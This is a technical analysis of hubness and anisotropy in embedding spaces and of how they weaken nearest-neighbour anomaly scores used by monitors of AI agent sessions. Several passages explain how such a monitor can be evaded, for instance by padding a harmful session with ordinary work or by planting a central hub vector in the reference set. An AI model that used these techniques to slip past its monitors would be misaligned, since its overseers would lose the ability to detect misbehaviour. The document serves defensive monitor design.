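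The theorem describes average distances, and Radovanović and colleagues leave a formal link to skewness for future work. A 1985 theorem by Newman and Rinott provides part of that link for independent coordinates and Euclidean distance. If the dimension goes to infinity first and then the number of points does, the probability that a given point is not the nearest neighbour of any other point tends to 1, while the variance of $N_1$ tends to infinity. This means that almost every point becomes an antihub and a tiny minority of points fill the nearest-neighbour lists.

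If the dimension instead stays fixed while the number of points grows, hubness disappears in all the settings that theorists have studied. This is unlikely to help people building monitors, because the number of points needed to fill a space grows extremely fast with its dimension. Salvy and colleagues state flatly that a larger sample does not remove hubness. Deleting the hubs doesn't help either, since the next most central points become hubs.

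### Centre or density?

Cosine similarity produces no hubs on normal data centred at the origin, even in 100 dimensions. Differences in length make some points more central than others under Euclidean distance, but cosine similarity ignores length and compares only directions. The directions of such data are spread evenly over a sphere, where no position is more central than any other. Under Euclidean distance, Salvy and colleagues find no hubs among 20,000 points spread evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions, while normal data in the same number of dimensions have strong hubs.

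High dimension is therefore not enough to cause hubness, and the sphere is a counterexample. Lopez Fune found in simulations that skewness and the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) both rise with dimension, but overstates the case by calling hubness a generic consequence of high-dimensional geometry.

Obraczka and Rahm (2021) describe hubness as not yet well understood and mention a rival explanation by Low and colleagues (2013), who attribute it to density gradients, meaning changes in how tightly points are packed from one place to the next. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where points are denser, towards the peaks of the distribution. An edge has the same effect because neighbours can only lie inward. In a square with sides of length 1, 19 per cent of the area is within 0.05 of an edge. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, more than 99.99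 per cent of the volume is that close to a face, which explains how uniform data can have hubs even though their density is constant inside the cube.

Both explanations account for hubs in normally distributed data, where density peaks at the centre. The density explanation also accounts for the hubs that form when points are spread unevenly over a sphere, as the directions of embeddings usually are. When Salvy and colleagues scaled real embeddings to length one, hubness fell but did not disappear. The average share of points that appeared in no neighbour list fell from 20 to 12 per cent. Using cosine similarity therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will avoid hubs.

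### Intrinsic dimension in 50 real datasets

Radovanović and colleagues also measured the skewness of $N_{10}$ in 50 real datasets. These included general machine-learning data, measurements of gene activity and word counts from documents, but no neural embeddings. Skewness ranged from −0.15 to 8.8 and was highest for a set of film reviews. Its rank correlation was 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

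Two of the datasets illustrate the difference. One has 253 samples from an ovarian cancer study, with 15,154 numbers per sample, but its estimated intrinsic dimension is only 9.6 and its skewness is 0.76. The other has 351 radar measurements with 34 numbers each, and both its estimated intrinsic dimension (13.6) and its skewness (1.72) are higher.

To test the role of intrinsic dimension, Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values within each coordinate independently. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the relationships between coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension rises to the full number of coordinates. Skewness increased in the vast majority of high-dimensional datasets. For 2,000 images of handwritten digits described by 216 features, it rose from 0.83 to 5.49. A monitor whose encoder has 4,096 coordinates may therefore have mild or severe hubness, depending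 on the intrinsic dimension of its reference set.

Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of their cluster. For the handwritten digits, k-occurrence had a rank correlation of −0.11 with distance to the mean of the whole dataset and −0.69 with distance to the nearest cluster mean. The second correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of clusters that made it strongest. Still, a reference set with several kinds of ordinary work may well have separate hubs for each kind.

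*Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* (Flexer and Schnitzer, 2015) describes antihubs as points that lie far from all the others. Hubs are also unusual because they lie near a centre, and very few points do in high dimensions.

### Measures that are easier to interpret

A skewness of 19 indicates strong hubness but doesn't say how many points are affected. Its largest possible value also grows with the number of points, so figures from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare. The antihub share is more direct. It is the proportion of points that appear in no list at all:

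$$A^k = \frac{\#\{x : N_k(x) = 0\}}{n}.$$

A companion measure for hubs is the average k-occurrence of the 1 per cent of points with the highest counts, divided by $k$. A value of 10 means that these points appear ten times as often as the average point and fill 10 per cent of the places in all the nearest-neighbour lists.

The Robin Hood index measures inequality across the whole distribution:

$$R = \frac{\sum_x \lvert N_k(x) - k \rvert}{2nk}.$$

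Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues proposed the Robin Hood index, $R$, as a hubness measure in *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data* (2018). It is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every point to appear equally often, according to the documentation of kiez, a software library for nearest-neighbour search. In the five-point example, three of the five places would have to be reassigned, so $R = 0.6$. The antihub share is also 0.6, but the two measures generally differ when $k$ is above 1.

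These formulas assume that points and their neighbours come from the same set. A monitor can instead count how often each reference vector appears in the lists of separate queries, but the antihub share then needs a baseline. *HypRAG* (2026) reports such a test, in which 6,980 search queries each retrieved 10 of 100,000 stored passages. With one encoder, 97.45 per cent of passages were never retrieved, and skewness reached 141. The queries had only 69,800 places to fill, so at least 30 per cent of passages had to go unretrieved, and random retrieval would have left out about 50 per cent. The encoder left out far more than that, with about 2,550 passages taking every place. This encoder is an extreme case. It places texts in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and represents each passage by the vector of a single token. *HypRAG* attributes the hubs to pooling methods that pull vectors towards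 the origin.

### Hubness in image, audio and text encoders

Salvy and colleagues measured hubness with $k=5$ in embeddings from four image encoders, each applied to four image datasets, and from one audio encoder applied to a music collection. Without hubness, the most popular 1 per cent of points would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1 per cent of points would be antihubs. Every encoder exceeded both figures by a wide margin:

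| Encoder | Coordinates | Popularity of the top 1% (average = 1) | Antihub share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, images | 4,096 | 9.8 to 16.6 | 20% to 31% |
| Inceptionv3, images | 2,048 | 5.7 to 12.9 | 20% to 28% |
| DINOv2, images | 1,024 | 4.4 to 6.5 | 10% to 14% |
| DINOv3, images | 4,096 | 8.0 to 10.1 | 20% to 26% |
| CLAP, audio | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

The mildest image result came from DINOv2 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where 10 per cent of the images were still antihubs. Among the image encoders, DINOv2 produces embeddings with the fewest coordinates, but the encoders also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension.

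*Are we describing the same sound?* (Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tests text encoders for hubs on 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances. With $k=8$ and cosine similarity, the Robin Hood index was 0.25 for OpenAI's ada-002, 0.24 for Alibaba's GTE and 0.39 for BGE, another general-purpose encoder, against 0.13 for a random baseline. This shows that text encoders can have hubs, but so few terms from one narrow subject give little idea of how severe the hubs would be in a large reference set.

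### Useful and harmful hubs in language models

In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) provide evidence closer to monitors that use activations. They tested five open language models released between 2022 and 2024, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, on 50,000 text fragments from each of three corpora. They set $k=10$ and counted anything with a k-occurrence of at least 100 as a hub.

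To predict the next token, a language model compares its vector for the text so far with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues treat one minus the probability as a distance, so a text's ten nearest neighbours are the ten most probable next tokens. They prove that this distance concentrates only if the predictions approach a uniform distribution. The probabilities of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary sum to 1, so the average distance is always $1 - 1/v$. The variance of the distances is the average squared difference between a token's probability and $1/v$, so it approaches zero only if all tokens become equally likely.

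Hubness was nevertheless very strong, with a skewness above 40 for every model and corpus. The hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, and their k-occurrence followed their frequency in the kind of text the model was given. When the model Pythia was given a varied sample of web and other text, k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies from the same corpus, but only 0.25 with frequencies from a corpus of books. Removing these hubs would remove accurate information about language, because Pythia's top prediction was correct 39 per cent of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28 per cent for other tokens.

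A monitor instead compares the vectors of two texts. Nielsen and colleagues represented each fragment by its last token's vector from the last layer and looked for the fragment's neighbours among the others in the same corpus. The table gives the range of skewness across the three corpora. The cosine figures come from Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length one, which ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

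| Model | Skewness, Euclidean | Skewness, cosine | Highest k-occurrence, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 9.15 to 12.43 | 5.11 to 6.19 | 918 |
| OLMo | 3.24 to 3.69 | 3.25 to 3.69 | 239 |
| OPT | 6.16 to 10.99 | 6.14 to 11.00 | 700 |
| Mistral | 7.41 to 43.26 | unreliable | 2,723 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 to 5.62 | 3.11 to 3.93 | 323 |

The average k-occurrence is 10, so Mistral's largest hub appeared in about 270 times as many lists as the average fragment. Cosine similarity roughly halved the skewness for Pythia, reduced it slightly for Llama and made no difference for OLMo or OPT. The paper reports the same skewness for Mistral with cosine similarity, 70.69, on all three corpora. This is probably an error, since the hub counts beside it imply a skewness below 60.

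Nielsen and colleagues call these nuisance hubs because the hubs in the examples they examined were neighbours of texts with largely unrelated meanings. They conclude that comparing language-model representations by Euclidean or cosine distance carries a high risk of them. The examples are weaker evidence than the counts. A last-layer vector mainly serves to predict the next token, and the 20-word fragments stopped at arbitrary points, so two fragments could be close because similar words were likely to follow. A monitor that pools over a long transcript or reads a middle layer could have more or less hubness.

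Comparing vocabulary vectors with one another gave clearer examples of nuisance hubs, mostly control characters, long runs of spaces and placeholder entries. For OLMo, Mistral and Llama, skewness was between 48 and 120 even though the Euclidean distances between these vectors ranged down to zero, a spread that concentration would not produce. Hubs can therefore occur even when distances are well spread.

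Pythia's developers released copies of the model from different stages of training, and hubness varies widely among them even though the number of coordinates is the same. After 512 training steps, the fragments had no hubs and a skewness of about 1.5, measured with Euclidean distance. After 64,000 steps, skewness was between 15 and 45, depending on the corpus. By the end of training, at 143,000 steps, it had fallen to between 9 and 12. Hubness measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

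## What hubs and antihubs do to nearest-neighbour anomaly scores

A nearest-neighbour monitor treats a short distance as evidence that a query resembles normal behaviour. Hubs weaken this evidence because they are close to many queries that they don't resemble, so the monitor can miss a misbehaving case that lands near one. Antihubs cause the opposite error, because an ordinary case that lies far from the centre has no close neighbours and can trigger a false alarm. Flexer and Schnitzer (2013), in *Using mutual proximity for novelty detection in audio music similarity*, expect that in systems that detect unfamiliar music, hubs will be hard to reject as novel and antihubs will probably always be rejected.

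### How one hub can hide misbehaviour

Suppose a monitor stores 10,000 ordinary sessions as 768-dimensional vectors, in ten clusters of 1,000, one for each kind of work. Each cluster's centre is 15 units from the overall mean, and each session is about 20 units from its cluster's centre in a random direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, a session is about 25 units from the overall mean. Its nearest neighbour, which belongs to the same cluster, is about 26 units away.

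Now suppose a misbehaving session is also 25 from the overall mean, but in a direction unrelated to any of the clusters. The closest ordinary session is about 33 away, so the monitor can easily distinguish the misbehaving session from a normal one.

Then someone adds a single vector at the overall mean to the reference set, perhaps from a generic log that has a little in common with every kind of work. This vector is about 25 from each ordinary session and from the misbehaving one. It becomes the nearest neighbour of most ordinary sessions, which makes it an extreme hub. With $k=1$, normal and misbehaving queries now get about the same score, and no new threshold can separate them. The local outlier factor with $k=1$ fails too, because it divides the query's distance to the hub by a number that depends only on the hub.

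A larger $k$ gives some protection. With $k=10$, the score depends on the tenth neighbour, so hiding the misbehaving session would take ten such vectors. Most real hubs are probably less central than this one, but a reference set can contain many of them.

### A vector at the exact mean

A query at the centre can get a misleadingly low anomaly score even when the reference set has no vector there. In the earlier example with 768 independent standard normal coordinates and no clusters, a query at the exact mean lies about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ from each reference vector, while normal cases lie about $\sqrt{1536} \approx 39.2$ from one another. Even the closest two of 10,000 reference vectors are about 34 apart, so the query at the mean scores as more normal than any real case.

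But no normal case lies near the mean; the closest of the 10,000 is about 25 away. A monitor that modelled how far normal cases lie from the mean would score this query as highly anomalous.

A formula that Angiulli uses to study concentration gives the nearest-neighbour score of any query in this example:

$$s_k(q)^2 \approx \lVert q \rVert^2 + d + \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\sqrt{2d + 4\lVert q \rVert^2}.$$

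$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first two terms are the average squared distance to the reference vectors, and the last adjusts for taking the $k$-th closest. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.001)$ is −3.09, and the score is about 25.4 for the query at the mean and 36.4 for a typical normal query. Normal scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the query at the mean scores roughly 20 standard deviations less anomalous than a typical normal query.

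A real query is unlikely to land exactly on the mean, but moving partway towards it can cancel out the effect of a genuine deviation on the score. In an earlier version of this example, one kind of misbehaviour shifted every coordinate by 0.5, and a monitor caught about 98 per cent of cases. Suppose these cases also vary less than normal ones, so that each coordinate has a variance of 0.75 instead of 1. The average squared length of their vectors is then $768 \times (0.75 + 0.5^2) = 768$, the same as for normal cases, so the monitor would give them ordinary scores.

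Averaging can have the same effect. Suppose a monitor embeds a long session by averaging the vectors of its two halves. One half contains the misbehaviour that shifts every coordinate by 0.5, and the other is ordinary and unrelated. The misbehaving half alone would have an average squared distance of 1,728 to the reference vectors, well above the normal 1,536. The average of the two halves has a squared distance of only about 1,200, because random differences between the halves partly cancel. An attacker could therefore hide a harmful session by padding it with ordinary work. This works only if the query mixes more material than the reference sessions do, because similar averaging would pull those towards the centre too.

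A monitor can guard against this by raising an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Zimek and colleagues give a reason to do so. They note that antihubs may look like outliers by distance without being unusual, whereas hubs are rare and could count as outliers in a probabilistic sense. However, both kinds of alarm must then share one limit on false alarms. Scaling every vector to length one also rules out a query at the centre of the sphere, although some directions can still be more central than others.

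### Why different scores share the bias

Changing the score doesn't necessarily help. The next table compares four queries in the 768-coordinate example, again with 10,000 reference vectors and $k=10$. The central and remote queries are normal cases whose squared distances from the mean are three standard deviations below and above average, respectively. The reverse-neighbour count is the number of reference vectors that would have the query among their own ten nearest neighbours. The last column gives Angiulli's Concentration Free Outlier Factor (CFOF). All figures are approximate.

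| Query | Distance from mean | Distance to 10th neighbour | Local outlier factor | Reverse-neighbour count | CFOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 0 | 25.4 | 0.98 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Central | 25.5 | 34.9 | 1.00 | 480 | 0.0002 |
| Typical | 27.7 | 36.4 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Remote | 29.8 | 37.9 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.4 |

A low reverse-neighbour count indicates an anomaly, while for the other scores a high value does. All four scores rank the queries in the same order, from the one at the mean as the most normal to the remote one as the most anomalous, even though the remote query comes from the same distribution as the reference set and the query at the mean does not.

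For the nearest-neighbour distance, this follows from the formula above, because a normal query's score depends almost entirely on its distance from the mean. If the monitor flags the top 1 per cent of scores, its false alarms are mostly the normal cases farthest from the mean, nearly all of which are antihubs. The overall false-alarm rate is still correct, but if one group of users tends to produce such cases, perhaps because they write in a less common language, they will get far more than their share of the false alarms.

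The local outlier factor can correct for clusters of different density, but here the neighbours of every query are fairly central. A remote query is therefore less densely surrounded than its neighbours, and its factor rises. For the query at the mean, the nearest reference vectors are about 25 away, but their own tenth neighbours are about 35 away. The reachability distance is the larger of the two, which hides how unusually close the query is to its neighbours, so the query appears about as densely surrounded as they are, with a factor of 0.98.

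### Reverse-neighbour counts and ties

Some detectors use k-occurrence itself as the anomaly score. ODIN, an early example, flags the points that appear in the fewest neighbour lists. For a query outside the reference set, the count is

$$N_k(q) = \#\{i : \lVert q - x_i \rVert \leq \text{dist}_k(x_i)\},$$

where $\text{dist}_k(x_i)$ is the distance from reference vector $x_i$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. A monitor can compute these distances in advance, but it must then compare each query with every reference vector instead of searching for the closest few.

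In low dimensions, this score adapts well to clusters of different density because each reference vector has its own standard of closeness. In high dimensions, hubness makes a large share of points tie at or near zero. With uniform random data, Angiulli found that about 20 per cent of points in 10 dimensions already had a count no more than a fifth of the largest hub's. In 100 dimensions, the vast majority of counts were close to zero relative to the largest hub's, and the results were much the same in 10,000.

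Ties are a serious problem for a monitor with a fixed false-alarm target. In the 768-coordinate example, roughly 40 per cent of normal queries have a count of zero, the most anomalous score possible. A conformal p-value includes ties, so no query can have a p-value below about 0.4, and a monitor with a target of 1 per cent can never raise an alarm. Breaking ties at random would restore the target rate, but the monitor would then catch only about 2.5 per cent of the misbehaving cases with a count of zero.

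Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2015) take a more favourable view of antihubs in *Reverse nearest neighbors in unsupervised distance-based outlier detection*. They dispute the belief that high dimension makes every point an almost equally good outlier, and show that distance-based methods can produce scores with more contrast in high-dimensional data. They also explain how antihubs relate to outliers and to existing detection methods. Their experiments on synthetic and real datasets compare nearest-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor, an angle-based method and several detectors based on reverse neighbours.

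Outliers are often antihubs, since a point far from everything else will rarely be a near neighbour of any other point. But an antihub isn't necessarily an anomaly. All the antihubs in the 768-coordinate example are normal, so a score that separates them sharply from the other normal cases has high contrast without detecting any misbehaviour. More contrast helps a monitor only if misbehaving cases are more remote than any normal case, as they were in Schubert's simulations, where the outlier differed in every coordinate.

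Radovanović and colleagues recognize that ties limit reverse-neighbour scores, and attribute the ties to hubness and to counts being whole numbers. One remedy is to raise $k$, possibly to a size comparable with the reference set. With $k = 1{,}000$ in the 768-coordinate example, far fewer than 1 per cent of normal queries have a count of zero. However, a larger $k$ takes more computation and can make the score miss a query that is unusual only compared with a small group of similar cases.

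They also propose AntiHub², which combines a point's own count with the sum of its neighbours' counts. This breaks most ties because two points with counts of zero usually have different neighbours, but how useful that is depends on the data. In the 768-coordinate example, the neighbours of typical and remote queries are equally central, at about 26.4 from the mean, so the extra term is almost pure noise. The method could also make misbehaviour near hubs harder to detect, because a query whose neighbours are hubs gets a large sum and therefore a more normal score.

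### CFOF

CFOF avoids ties by turning the question around. Instead of fixing $k$ and counting how many points have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours, it fixes that number and finds how large the neighbourhoods must be. For a chosen fraction $\varrho$ of a dataset with $n$ points,

$$\text{CFOF}(x) = \min_{1 \leq k' \leq n} \left\{ \frac{k'}{n} : N_{k'}(x) \geq n\varrho \right\}.$$

Angiulli illustrates this with 14 points in a plane, where each point must have three reverse neighbours and counts as its own first neighbour. One point lies alone in a corner. When each point lists its nine nearest neighbours, the isolated point appears in only two lists, including its own. It first appears in three when the list length $k'$ is ten, so its score is 10/14. A central point would appear in three lists at a much smaller $k'$.

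Angiulli's proof that these scores keep their spread assumes independent coordinates with the same distribution. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a point's squared distance from the mean exceeds the average, and let $\kappa$ be the kurtosis of a coordinate, which measures how heavy the tails of its distribution are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. In very high dimensions,

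$$\text{CFOF}(x) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{z\sqrt{\kappa - 1} + 2\Phi^{-1}(\varrho)}{\sqrt{\kappa + 3}}\right).$$

This formula does not contain the dimension $d$, and $z$ is approximately standard normal when $d$ is large, so the distribution of scores settles into a fixed shape instead of shrinking to a point. With normal data and $\varrho = 0.01$, a point with $z=3$ scores 0.43, about 15 times as much as a typical point, which scores 0.03. By contrast, the remote query's tenth neighbour is only 4 per cent farther away than the typical query's in 768 dimensions, and 0.4 per cent farther in 76,800. Angiulli proves that nearest-neighbour distances and local outlier factors concentrate in this way whether $k$ is fixed or grows in proportion to the dataset.

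Simulations agree with the theory. Angiulli generated datasets of 1,000 random points with between 1 and 10,000 dimensions and divided each score's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio fell towards zero for the average distance to 50 neighbours, the local outlier factor and an angle-based score, but not for CFOF. For isolation forest, which cuts the data at random along single coordinates and counts the cuts needed to isolate a point, the ratio fell from 0.103 to 0.018 on normally distributed data. In 10,000 dimensions, the isolation forest score hardly depended on a point's distance from the mean of the data, so the ranking of points had deteriorated as well as the spread of scores.

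The wider spread doesn't improve detection here. Angiulli also proves that, in very high dimensions, the points farthest from the mean have the highest CFOF. In the same model, the nearest-neighbour distance also rises with distance from the mean, so a calibrated monitor would flag the same queries with either score. CFOF removes the ties in reverse-neighbour counts, but it still gives a query exactly at the mean the lowest possible score.

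The rankings can differ when the data form clusters. CFOF depends only on the order of distances, so moving a cluster or changing its scale leaves the scores within it unchanged, as long as it stays well separated from the others. Angiulli demonstrates this with two clusters of 250 points, one a shifted copy of the other at half the scale. Corresponding points had the highest scores in both clusters.

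This works only if every cluster contains at least a fraction $\varrho$ of the data. Suppose $\varrho = 0.01$ and a reference set of 10,000 sessions includes one rare kind of ordinary work with 50 sessions, while every other kind has about 1,000. Each session needs 100 reverse neighbours, but a rare session can get at most 50 from its own cluster. The rest must come from other clusters, whose sessions have about 1,000 closer neighbours, so every rare session scores above 0.1. Scores in the larger clusters stay below about 0.1, so the monitor would rank all 50 rare sessions as more anomalous than any other session.

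Angiulli reports that on datasets with labelled outliers, CFOF is likely to have settings that rank the outliers better than other methods do, but finding those settings requires labels. Computing exact CFOF scores requires all the pairwise distances in the reference set. Angiulli's faster version estimates the scores from random samples, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

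### Tests on music

Flexer and Schnitzer provide evidence from real music data, treating an unfamiliar genre as the anomaly. Their data was a standard collection of 1,000 thirty-second recordings, divided equally among ten genres. They summarized the sound of each recording as a normal distribution over 20 acoustic features, and measured the distance between two songs by how much their distributions differed. They withheld one genre at a time and split the other 900 songs into 90 per cent for reference and 10 per cent for testing.

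They compared two detectors. One divides a query's distance to its nearest reference song by that song's distance to its own nearest neighbour, and rejects the query if the ratio is too large. The other uses mutual proximity, a correction for hubness that converts a distance into an estimate of how likely it is that two songs are each other's nearest neighbours. These are the results at settings where the two detectors rejected about the same share of novel songs:

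| Detector | Novel songs rejected | Familiar songs wrongly rejected | Genre accuracy on accepted songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 92% | 64% | 93% |
| Mutual proximity | 93% | 54% | 98% |

Mutual proximity also did better at the other thresholds they tried. But a detector that rejects more than half of all familiar songs would be useless as a monitor. The experiment also doesn't establish that fixing hubs and antihubs caused the improvement, because the two detectors differ in other ways. Flexer and Schnitzer left that question for later work.

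*Hubness-Aware Outlier Detection for Music Genre Recognition* (Flexer, 2016) compares a classic distance-based detector with two designed to counter hubness, on two standard collections of music labelled by genre. Antihubs caused many of the detection errors, and a hubness-aware method reduced those errors. The result supports the concern that ordinary but remote cases cause false alarms. It is less clear how large the effect would be for an AI monitor, because a new genre can change the sound of a whole recording, while an agent's misbehaviour may occupy only a few steps of a long session.

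## Anisotropy and cosine scores

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but this removes the advantage that central vectors have under Euclidean distance only if embeddings spread over many directions around the origin. Real embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they use some directions far more than others. They may share a large mean vector, so they all point roughly the same way, or they may vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. Many encoders have both problems. A large mean mainly makes thresholds unreliable, while dominant directions can also distort the ranking of cases.

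### A large shared mean

Write each embedding as $x = \mu + z$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all the embeddings and $z$ is the centred part, which averages zero. Let $v = \mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2$ be the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. For two unrelated texts, every product that involves a centred part averages zero, so the average dot product is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The average squared length of an embedding is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + v$. If lengths don't vary much, dividing one by the other gives

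$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + v}.$$

Suppose $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 19$ and $v = 1$. Unrelated texts then have an average cosine of 0.95. If two related texts have centred parts with a cosine of 0.5, and each centred part has length 1 and is perpendicular to the mean, the cosine between the full vectors is $(19 + 0.5)/20 = 0.975$. If the centred parts instead point in opposite directions, the cosine between the full vectors is still 0.90.

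A monitor that raises an alarm when a query's cosine similarity to its nearest reference vector drops below 0.8 would never fire on such data. An unrelated query would need a centred part about three times the normal length to score below 0.8. A monitor that flags queries with a similarity above 0.8 to known attacks would flag every query.

A large shared mean can raise cosine scores without changing their ranking. In the example, the cosine is $(19 + c)/20$, where $c$ is the cosine between the centred parts, so a higher $c$ always gives a higher score. AUROC and conformal p-values would therefore be the same if the monitor subtracted the mean first. Euclidean distance doesn't depend on the mean, because $\mu$ cancels in $x - y$.

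The order does change when centred parts differ in length. If the mean is much longer than the centred parts, then

$$1 - \cos(x, y) \approx \frac{\lVert z_x - z_y \rVert^2}{2\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

counting only the components of $z_x$ and $z_y$ perpendicular to the mean. Cosine similarity then behaves like Euclidean distance, and vectors with short centred parts regain their advantage as neighbours. This may be one reason why switching to cosine similarity did so little to reduce hubness in some language models.

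### A few dominant directions

Now suppose that the mean is zero and that an embedding has 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates. One has variance 100 and the other 767 have variance 0.1 each. The total variance is 176.7, so the first coordinate supplies 57 per cent of the expected squared distance between two texts. It also accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in squared distance across pairs of texts, because its squared difference has a standard deviation of about 283, compared with about 8 for the sum over all the others.

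If that coordinate tracks text length, a monitor that scores queries by their average squared distance to the reference set will flag the longest and shortest texts. If the misbehaving transcripts in a test happen to be unusually long, the monitor would then separate them from the others because of their length rather than their misbehavior.

The same monitor would miss misbehaviour that appears in the other 767 coordinates. Suppose misbehaviour shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor would catch about 1.1 per cent of cases, hardly better than guessing. If the dominant coordinate were removed, it would catch about 98 per cent.

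Vector length affects a nearest-neighbour score less. In a large reference set, most queries have many reference vectors of similar length, so the other coordinates still influence which of them are closest. But if a harmless query's vector is longer than almost all the reference vectors, it has no neighbours of similar length and its score will be high.

Cosine similarity doesn't solve the problem either. Two texts have a cosine of about 0.57 if their first coordinates are both 10, and about −0.57 if one is 10 and the other is −10. For unrelated texts, the other 767 coordinates typically change these values by only about 0.016. The positive and negative cosines cancel, so the mean over random pairs is zero even though a single coordinate determines the result of nearly every comparison.

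A mean cosine near zero is therefore no evidence that dominant directions are absent, and after centring it is hardly evidence of anything. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if $K$ centred vectors have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that, for activations of the small language model Pythia-160m, centring reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002, and describes the result as consistent with an even spread around the origin. The drop confirms a shared mean, but centres with one dominant direction would have given much the same result.

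The builder of a monitor therefore needs a separate measure for each form of anisotropy. The mean cosine of random pairs detects a shared mean. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length, and calls the two complementary. But when the vectors have similar lengths, the square of this ratio is roughly the mean cosine, so both measure the same thing. Detecting dominant directions requires a measure of variance, such as the share held by the largest coordinate, or IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as variance becomes more even across directions. Shifting the mean does not change IsoScore, as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out.

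### From word vectors to rogue dimensions

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) described both forms of anisotropy in older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In every set they tested, the length of the mean vector was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After they subtracted the mean, roughly ten of 300 directions had much more variance than the rest, and the top two largely reflected how common a word was. Even a ratio of one half implies a mean cosine of only about 0.25, which is mild by later standards.

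Models that compute a different vector for a word in each context are far more anisotropic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine between random words in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh recommends comparing each cosine with the average for random pairs. If that average is 0.99, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair.

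Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to between one and five coordinates per model, which they call rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, another early language model, one coordinate averages 180, while the rest average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They point out that a large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine equally. Rogue dimensions also vary a lot, so they determine which pairs look similar as well as raising the cosines. When they deleted one coordinate from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6 per cent of the variation in the old ones.

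These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. A monitor that uses the last token's vector could therefore end up separating texts by whether they finish with a full stop.

Setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so a coordinate can dominate cosine similarity while having little effect on a model's predictions. Similarly, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that training some simpler, linear models does not determine a unique set of cosine similarities, so the values can be arbitrary.

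### Current measurements

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the mean cosine between random vectors in seven models, using 2,000 vectors from each. It was 0.997 for GPT-2 (with a standard deviation of 0.003), 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.821 for BERT, but 0.059 for the older word2vec. Two encoders given contrastive training, which pushes unrelated texts apart, had intermediate values of 0.386 and 0.475.

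Their main experiment shows how anisotropy can distort a comparison between groups. It used a standard bias test that measures whether one set of words has higher cosine similarity than another to a third set, such as pleasant words. In GPT-2's original embeddings, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were. After whitening, the instruments were closer, as people would expect. In 12 of the 70 combinations of model and test, whitening removed a statistically significant difference, and in 10 it created one. Most of these cases have no correct answer to check against, but they show that a gap in cosine scores can appear or disappear when the geometry of the space changes.

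Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both forms of anisotropy in 19 encoders. These eight show how independent they can be:

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
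| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

E5-large has no dominant coordinate, yet its mean cosine is higher than Qwen2.5-7B's. Parupudi attributes GPT-2's mean cosine of 0.996 to its dominant direction. However, high variance along that direction would by itself produce as many negative cosines as positive ones, so the embeddings' mean along it must also be far from zero.

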